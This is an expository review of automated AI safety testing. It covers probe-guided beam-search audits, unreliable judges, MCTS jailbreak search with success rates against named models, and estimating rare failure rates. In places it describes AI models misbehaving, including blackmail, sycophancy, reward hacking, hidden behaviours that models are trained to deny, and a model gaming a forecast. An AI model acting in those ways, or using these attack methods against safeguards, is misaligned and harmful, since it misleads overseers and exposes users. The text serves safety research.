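Training chooses the weights $w$ that bring these estimates closest to the values from the past audits, and leaves the target unchanged. Jao and Lampinen call the result a value probe, and trained a separate one for each behaviour. A probe is much simpler than a value network in Go, which has to learn what features of a position matter. The probe works only if the target already represents the relevant features in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

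The probe then guides a beam search:

1. The search keeps four conversations. For each one, the auditor proposes two messages and the target replies to both, which makes eight candidates.
2. The probe scores the eight candidates. The search keeps the best four and drops the others for good.
3. It repeats this for 12 turns.
4. The judge scores every exchange, and the highest score is the result of the audit.

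An audit uses 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 replies from the target. Following both proposals at every turn without dropping any would take 8,190.

Unlike MCTS, beam search can't return to a branch it has dropped, so one bad estimate can make it discard a conversation that would have ended in a failure. Its advantages are that it uses a fixed amount of compute and can run branches in parallel. Jao and Lampinen also sketch an MCTS version, in which the probe would evaluate new nodes and the search would continue some conversations to the end, but they have not tested it.

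### How much the search and the probes added

The targets were three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of models from Google whose weights are public. Jao and Lampinen tested 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare. The list came from a related tool that Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present in *Bloom*. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, served as the auditor for every method, and each method had ten audits per behaviour. The Petri audits stopped once they had used as many tokens as the beam searches. The table shows the average peak score:

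| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random selection | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, probe trained on averages | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, probe trained on maximums | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, language model as evaluator | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Random selection kept four of the eight candidates by chance, without an evaluation function. It still beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on the other two. Most of the improvement over Petri therefore came from keeping several conversations going and trying two messages at every turn. Petri's auditor has to detect that a conversation is not making progress before it tries something else.

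The probes added another 0.06 to 0.10, a smaller gain but consistent across the three model sizes. Probes trained on averages and probes trained on maximums performed about the same, except on the smallest model, where maximums did slightly better. With only two proposals per conversation, the average and the maximum are usually close.

In the last row of the table, Claude Opus 4.8 read each candidate conversation and predicted how strongly the target would show the behaviour in the coming turns. The search used the median of three predictions, which took 3 × 96 = 288 extra calls per audit. The probes did about as well and needed almost no extra compute to run, because the target computes its activations anyway. But this comparison leaves out the earlier audits that supplied the probes' training data, in which a judge scored every turn.

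The probes also need access to the target's activations, so only the developer can use them on a closed model. An outside tester can still run beam search with random selection, which needs only the target's replies.

### Learning from the audits of a weaker model

A well-behaved target produces few high scores, so its own audits are a poor source of training data. Jao and Lampinen therefore reused the audits of the smallest model. They kept the conversations and the judge's scores, ran the text through a larger model to get its activations, and fitted a new probe without using any of the larger model's own replies.

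On the 12B and 27B models, these probes scored within about 0.01 of the ones trained on the models' own audits. On Gemma 4 31B, a model from the next generation, they scored 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random selection, and beat random selection on 15 of the 18 behaviours. KataGo's adversary similarly got its first wins against an old, weak network.

This would let a developer start a guided search as soon as a new model is ready. However, these models all belong to the Gemma family, and Jao and Lampinen did not test whether probes work across families. A probe trained on old audits may also miss a kind of failure that is new in the larger model.

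### The highest of many noisy scores

A wider search gives the judge more chances to score a harmless reply too high. Suppose a target never misbehaves, and the judge's scores for its replies follow a bell curve with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 12 scores will be about 0.36 on average, and the highest of 96 about 0.45.

Jao and Lampinen gave Petri and beam search the same number of tokens, but not necessarily the same number of scored replies. If Petri used its tokens on fewer exchanges, that could explain some of the gap between the two. It can't explain the probes' advantage over random selection, because both produce 96 replies per audit.

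Consistent errors by the judge could explain part of that advantage. If a judge always overrates a certain style of reply, a probe trained on its scores will steer toward that style, and a final judge with the same bias will score the result too highly. A tester can correct for a lucky score by scoring the best reply again with a fresh call to the judge, but this would not remove a consistent error.

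It is also unclear how many of the high-scoring conversations were failures. The judge was told to rate how strongly the target's replies "exhibit or move toward" the behaviour, so the score, like a miss distance, measures closeness to failure. An increase in the average peak from 0.57 to 0.80 could mean that more audits ended in failure or that more came close. To count failures, a tester would need to set a threshold and have people check the conversations that score above it.

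A judge may also give a high score to a conversation about blackmail in which the target did nothing wrong. Jao and Lampinen describe several checks for this. In one, the judge scores the scenario without the target's replies, and the scores should be close to zero.

### When the search finds the judge's mistakes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how well automated judges recognise harmful replies during attacks on language models. It uses 6,642 replies from five attack methods run on four models, all marked as harmful by one judge. People who rated the replies considered only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent, harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a balanced sample of these replies, four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

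These figures understate how well judges perform in ordinary use, because the sample left out the replies that the first judge had correctly marked as safe. The four judges were also specialised safety classifiers, some several years old, not models like Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a searcher works with the same kind of sample, since it uses only the replies that a judge has flagged.

The best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and keeps whatever the judge rates as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Another attack used a judge's feedback to improve its prompts, much as a value-guided search does. When this attack was used on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four judges could not distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones at all.

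In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 replies that a judge had marked as harmful. False alarms often affected the results of repeated sampling less than those of a single attempt, because most repeated runs had produced several marked replies and at least one was usually harmful.

Both results make sense if the judge's false alarms make up a larger share of a search's apparent successes when the target fails less often. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. If the target fails in 5 percent of replies, about 98 percent of the flagged replies are real failures. If it fails in one reply in 10,000, only about 9 percent are.

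*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If 22 percent of flagged replies are genuine and the errors are independent, a set of ten flagged replies will include at least one genuine failure 92 percent of the time. A panel of judges helped much less, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes, sometimes almost unanimously.

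People can check the most important conversations, but checking only a few leaves a lot of uncertainty. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked each of three judges on ten audits. One judge agreed with the person on seven, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 35 to 93 percent. In at least one disagreement, the person had misread the scoring instructions. The paper presents the check only as a way to detect large errors.

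A tester can avoid relying on a judge by searching for faults that someone has planted, because the right answer is then known. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. The most effective tools in its tests used other language models to write varied prompts for the target. Jao and Lampinen suggest testing value probes on such models to see whether higher peak scores mean that a search finds more real faults.

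### Messages the auditor never proposes

All the beam searches chose among messages from the same auditor. If the auditor never proposes a message that would lead to a failure, the search cannot find that failure with any evaluation function.

What the auditor proposes depends heavily on its instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, which in its tests meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Giving the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average score in all four combinations of auditor and target tested, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. That increase is about half the scale, proportionally more than beam search gained over Petri, although the two studies measured different things.

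The benchmark's abstract alone, one paragraph describing the test, had most of the same effect, so the records themselves explained little of the increase. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration, which other researchers had recommended to make audits more realistic, lowered the scores for two of the combinations, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Neither resource had a consistent effect on two other behaviours, harmful compliance and sycophancy. A low score from one version of an audit is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe.

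Training the auditor is another way to improve its proposals. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an auditor with reinforcement learning on whole conversations with the target. The auditor first writes a strategy and then a message that carries it out, which lets it explore more widely. An early version sent the same message every turn, so they added a penalty for repetition.

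With a few thousand queries to the target, this method reached average success rates of 45, 19 and 77 percent on three tasks. One task was to make the target apologise for a mistake when its answer had been correct. Fixed test conversations from existing benchmarks found few failures or none, because newer models had learned to pass them. Three thousand queries would be enough for about 31 beam-search audits, so training suits a tester who wants many examples of one behaviour better than one who wants to check many behaviours once.

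### Using a language model as the simulator

In *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply an idea similar to MuZero's learned model to testing language models. They use MCTS to look for a prompt that makes the target comply with a harmful request, and they use Mistral-7B, a small language model, as what they call a world model.

In this algorithm, each node of the tree is a prompt, and the world model writes the next prompt. Despite its name, it does not predict the target's replies. An action is a pair of style instructions, such as "concise" and "ambiguous". A judge model estimates how likely the new prompt is to succeed, which replaces the rollout, and the search combines this estimate with rewards for success, coherent text and short paths. The rest is ordinary MCTS with a version of the UCT formula.

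Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the world model to follow the style instructions and vary its output, not to imitate a particular target. It can therefore suggest prompts, but its training gives it no specific information about how the target will respond to them.

They compared the method with several others. PAIR uses a language model to revise a prompt repeatedly, TAP does the same in a tree and prunes weak branches, and GCG uses the target's internals to choose the text. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks:

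| Target | Better Red Teaming | TAP | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 90.0 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.1 | 45.6 | 37.5 | not tested |
| Claude 2.1 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 | not tested |
| Gemini Pro | 57.6 | 54.0 | 44.1 | not tested |

The method had the best result on three of these five targets and was within a point of the best on the other two. It needed an average of 14.1 queries on Vicuna 7B, compared with 16.8 for TAP and 20.7 for PAIR. Its lead over TAP, which is also a tree search, was large on the open models but small or absent on the closed ones.

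Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. On Vicuna 7B, the success rate fell to 51.8 percent without fine-tuning, 10 percent without the rewards and zero without MCTS. The zero can't be a fair measure of what tree search adds, because asking directly for the harmful content succeeded 20 percent of the time on the same target. The version without MCTS must have been unable to work at all. A better comparison would have chosen prompts at random and kept everything else the same, as Jao and Lampinen did with their beam search.

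The success rates depend on a classifier from the benchmark HarmBench, one of the four judges that did poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Chen and colleagues checked 10 percent of their cases by hand, but one of the two replies they print as examples of the method's output contains only general security advice.

*LLaVAShield* (2025) also uses MCTS, but its tree consists of conversations with text and images, and the real target writes every reply. When the search adds a node, it continues the conversation for a few more turns and uses the judge's score for the last reply as the result. Each round requires several replies from the target, but the search never relies on replies that the target would not give.

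Simulating the target also saves less for language models than for cars. An imitation of a language model is another language model, so it takes much less compute to run only if it is much smaller than the target, which probably makes it less accurate.

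## A runway detector: estimating how often a system fails from few runs

A search can find failures without showing how often they happen in normal use. In one test of a neural network that detects runways, the network failed in 57 percent of the search's runs, but its estimated failure rate on realistic landing approaches was about 0.6 percent. The first figure was much higher because the search concentrated on difficult approaches. Developers also need the realistic failure rate, because they may accept a failure that happens once in a billion flights but not one that happens once in a thousand.

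### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a target never fails in 3,000 runs drawn at random from realistic conditions. If its true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. For any large number of runs without a failure, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes how engineers use this kind of calculation to decide how many runs they need.

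The same 3,000 runs don't support such a limit if a searcher chose them. Suppose a driving program fails whenever it meets a cyclist in fog, which happens on 1 percent of real drives. If the searcher spends all its runs on pedestrians in clear weather because the miss distances there are small, it finds no failures. Random runs would have produced about 30.

A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would probably have found a failure in an unsafe system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a ratio. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the search finds a failure if the system is unsafe, and $q_0$ the probability that it finds one if the system is acceptably safe. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

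$$\frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, the ratio is 1/9, so a tester who started with even odds should now think there is a 10 percent chance that the system is unsafe. If the question were whether the failure rate is 0.1 or 0.05 percent, a random test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. But if $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the tester has learned nothing.

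Testers rarely know $q_1$. They can estimate it by running the search on systems with planted faults, such as the AuditBench models, but real faults may be harder to find. The probability can also change a lot during a search. Halfway through its training, the cyclic adversary won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but by the end it won more than 95 percent. For language models, Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and calls for ways to estimate the risk without finding a failing input.

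Published results often lack the details needed for either calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures. It points out that "0%" without a number of runs or a rounding rule doesn't even establish that there were no failures. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.0% could mean 4 failures in 10,000 runs.

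A developer who fixes each failure as it appears also needs to know how likely a new kind of failure is. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 3,000 random runs reveal 12 kinds of failure, 6 of them only once, the chance that the next run reveals a new kind is about 6 in 3,000, or 0.2 percent.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary limit is not valid under repeated checking, because a developer who checks after every run and stops at the first good result will sometimes stop because of luck. The basic method needs runs drawn at random from expected use, but an extension allows other ways of choosing runs if the tester knows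 how the choice differs from expected use.

### Bayesian safety validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds failures and estimates their rate from the same runs. The paper applies it to a prototype network that locates the runway in pictures from an aircraft's front camera. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the pictures, and a run counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. Each run gave only a yes-or-no result, so the search had no miss distance to guide it.

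For each run, the searcher chose an approach angle from 1 to 7 degrees and a distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The researchers assumed that real approach angles follow a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the aircraft needs detections more often as it gets closer. These assumptions give the likelihood $p(x)$ of each pair of inputs $x$.

The method fits a surrogate, a cheap model of the results so far. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby inputs tend to give similar results. For every untested point it gives a predicted probability of failure, $\hat{f}(x)$, and an uncertainty, $\hat{\sigma}(x)$, which is larger far from the tested points. In each round $t$, the method chooses three new runs by different rules, carries them out on the real network and refits the surrogate:

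1. Explore: choose the point with the highest $\hat{\sigma}(x)\,p(x)^{1/\alpha t}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. This favours uncertain points in realistic conditions. The exponent shrinks as $t$ grows, so the preference for realistic conditions fades.
2. Refine the boundary: choose the point with the highest $\left[\hat{f}(x)(1 - \hat{f}(x)) + 0.1\,\hat{\sigma}(x)\right]p(x)^{1/\alpha t}$. The product $\hat{f}(1-\hat{f})$ is largest at $\hat{f} = 0.5$, on the border between predicted failures and predicted successes.
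3. Sample failures: draw a point at random from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, with likelier points drawn more often.

At the end, the tester has a list of real failures, and the most likely failure is the one with the highest $p(x)$. The failure probability comes from the surrogate. The researchers placed a grid of 500 × 500 points over the two inputs and calculated

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat{g}(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

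where $\hat{g}(x_i)$ is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure at point $i$ and 0 otherwise. This takes 250,000 cheap predictions and no further simulator runs.

After 333 rounds, or 999 runs, the method had found 571 failures in several separate regions. It estimated the failure probability at 0.58 percent, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 runs. Random sampling would have found about six failures in 999 runs, which would put the rate between about 0.2 and 1.3 percent. That would also have been a rough estimate of the rate, but it would have shown much less about where the failures lie.

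The researchers did not know the network's true failure rate, so they checked the method on three artificial problems with known answers. For comparison, they fitted the same surrogate to 999 runs chosen without regard to earlier results, for example on a grid or at random:

| Where the failures lie | Error of the estimate, Bayesian safety validation | Error, four other ways of choosing runs |
|---|---|---|
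| One region, shaped like the runway detector's | 0.7% | 26 to 58% |
| Two separate squares | 0.7% | 17 to 27% |
| Three separate regions | 0.1% | 0.3 to 10% |

Another test on the two-squares problem compared the rules separately and together, with only 90 runs. All three together gave an error of 3.6 percent, and exploration alone gave 4.4 percent. Refining the boundary alone gave an error of 94 percent, because without exploration a search can use its runs on the edge of a single failure region.

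The detector test varied only two inputs. A grid with 500 values for each of six inputs would have about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ points, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the grid may not scale. They suggest adding weather, time of day and the aircraft's roll in later work.

The estimate also depends heavily on $p(x)$. Suppose the network failed on every approach steeper than 4.5 degrees. Raising the standard deviation of the approach angle from 0.5 to 0.6 degrees would increase the share of approaches that steep from 0.13 to 0.62 percent, nearly five times as many. The researchers recommend learning these distributions from recorded flights.

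### Correcting for the choice of runs

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate from deliberately chosen runs without a surrogate. The tester draws runs from a sampler $q$ that produces failures often, then weights each failure by the run's real-world probability divided by its probability under the sampler:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}$$

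Suppose the car ahead brakes hard on one drive in 1,000, and the sampler makes it brake hard in half of all runs. Each collision after hard braking then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 200 of 1,000 runs end in such a collision, the estimated rate of these collisions is 200 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0004 per drive, with a standard error of about 6 percent of that value. Random sampling would need about 625,000 runs to be as precise.

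Suppose the target also fails in a certain kind of fog, which occurs on six drives in 10,000. The true failure rate is then 0.001. If the sampler never produces the fog, the estimate stays at 0.0004 and its standard error looks just as small.

If the sampler produces the fog once in a million runs, the estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions. But 999 out of 1,000 tests of 1,000 runs each include no fog and give an estimate of 0.0004. In the other test, a single failure with a weight of 600 raises the estimate to about 0.6. A tester can prevent such extreme weights by drawing, say, a tenth of the runs from real conditions, which caps every weight at 10. Even then, the chance of seeing the fog in 1,000 runs is only about 6 percent.

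*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes an experiment in which this problem occurred. A controller had to keep a pendulum upright, and the pendulum could fall to the left or right. The cross-entropy method, a standard technique, learned a sampler that pushed in only one direction. The resulting estimates were about 54 percent too low and varied little over ten trials, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error.

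### A sampler that reacts to the situation

The cross-entropy sampler used the same distribution of disturbances at every step. Delecki and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that receives the current state and returns an average and a spread for the next disturbance. The weight of a run is then the product of the weights of its steps:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

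where $d$ gives the real likelihood of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. Long runs are difficult because small mismatches multiply. If $d$ exceeds $q$ by 10 percent at each of 200 steps, the weight is about 190 million.

To train the network, the method keeps a set of runs and gradually shifts it toward likely failures. Each new run may replace an old one, with a probability that depends on how close the new run came to failing and on its weight. The network then learns to make the stored runs more likely. This sampler learns to cover failures in proportion to their real probability, whereas adaptive stress testing trains policies to find the single most likely failure.

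The researchers gave each method 50,000 runs and compared the estimates with results from ten million random runs. The table shows the average error over ten trials:

| System | Failure probability | Random sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
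| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The sampler pushed the pendulum in both directions. In the F-16 problem, it chose six disturbances at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 numbers per run, compared with two for the runway detector. However, unlike Bayesian safety validation, the sampler needs a measure of how close a run came to failure. It also used about 50 times as many runs. At one minute each, 50,000 runs would take about 35 days on one machine.

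### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller test

A language model may get a few thousand prompts in testing and billions after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst prompt will be from a test in which no prompt may have caused a failure. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the behaviour. They then convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, the method assumes that for high scores

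$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it is multiplied by the same two thirds each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2 percent, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000.

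In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer about chemical or biological substances across 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. If the 72 percent and 1.7 figures describe the same forecasts, those off by more than a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller test that counted sampled replies containing a key piece of information, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

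The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data, and that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Users who change their prompts in response to the model's replies would break the second assumption.

Even when test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, a forecast can be far too low if a dangerous kind of prompt is rare. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show this in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, in experiments where a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32 percent of the prompts were attacks optimised against it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a set of 891 later prompts usually contained at least one. The forecast was also too low for all eleven models they tested on real prompts marked as toxic, where the behaviour being forecast was starting a reply with an offensive word.

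Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models to be easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

A model could improve its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. The researchers checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original version revealed the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version in none.

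### Estimating the failure rate for one prompt

Forecasting across prompts requires an elicitation probability for each prompt, and estimating a small probability by direct sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling instead. The method alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples replies from the altered model, and weights each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, while direct sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many.

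Rewording a prompt can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer in an estimated one in about a million replies. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19 percent. The rate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers.

Their estimates also accurately forecast the worst case among prompts left out of the test. But the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both groups, which probably made forecasting easier.

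Another approach is to measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mix a model's next-word predictions with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. As the share of the original model grows, the logarithm of the failure rate falls along a roughly straight line, which they extend to estimate the rate for the original model alone. The method was as good as direct sampling at identifying the prompts with rare failures, and it used up to 30 times fewer replies.

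A reader's comment on their post describes how the extrapolation could fail. Suppose the original model calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the less safe version uses only the insult "numbskull". The extrapolation would then estimate the total rate of insults at one in a million, about 11 times too low, because it would miss "buffoon".

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a similar weakness in importance sampling. They compared models before and after training meant to make failures rarer, and reversed the effect of that training to make failures common. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation when failures took one form, but was sometimes far off when they took several. Their method, which calculates both estimates from the same batch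 of replies, came within a factor of three of the directly measured rate in 37 of 41 cases. It worked for rates down to about one in 100,000, with at most about 1,000 labelled replies.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion by training a copy of the model and sampling from it. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95 percent of the estimates on GPT-2, a small early language model, were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Many test events were simple, such as certain words appearing, because the researchers needed to know the true probabilities.

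Weighted ensemble sampling comes closest to tree search. When a partial reply looks promising, the algorithm continues it several times and divides its probability weight among the copies. A partial reply with a weight of 0.001 might become four copies with a weight of 0.00025 each. The algorithm can thus focus on promising branches and still estimate the probability of failure by adding up the failures' weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations to identify promising partial replies, much as value probes do in an audit. On safety-related tasks, its estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from direct sampling, and the method did not require training a separate sampler.
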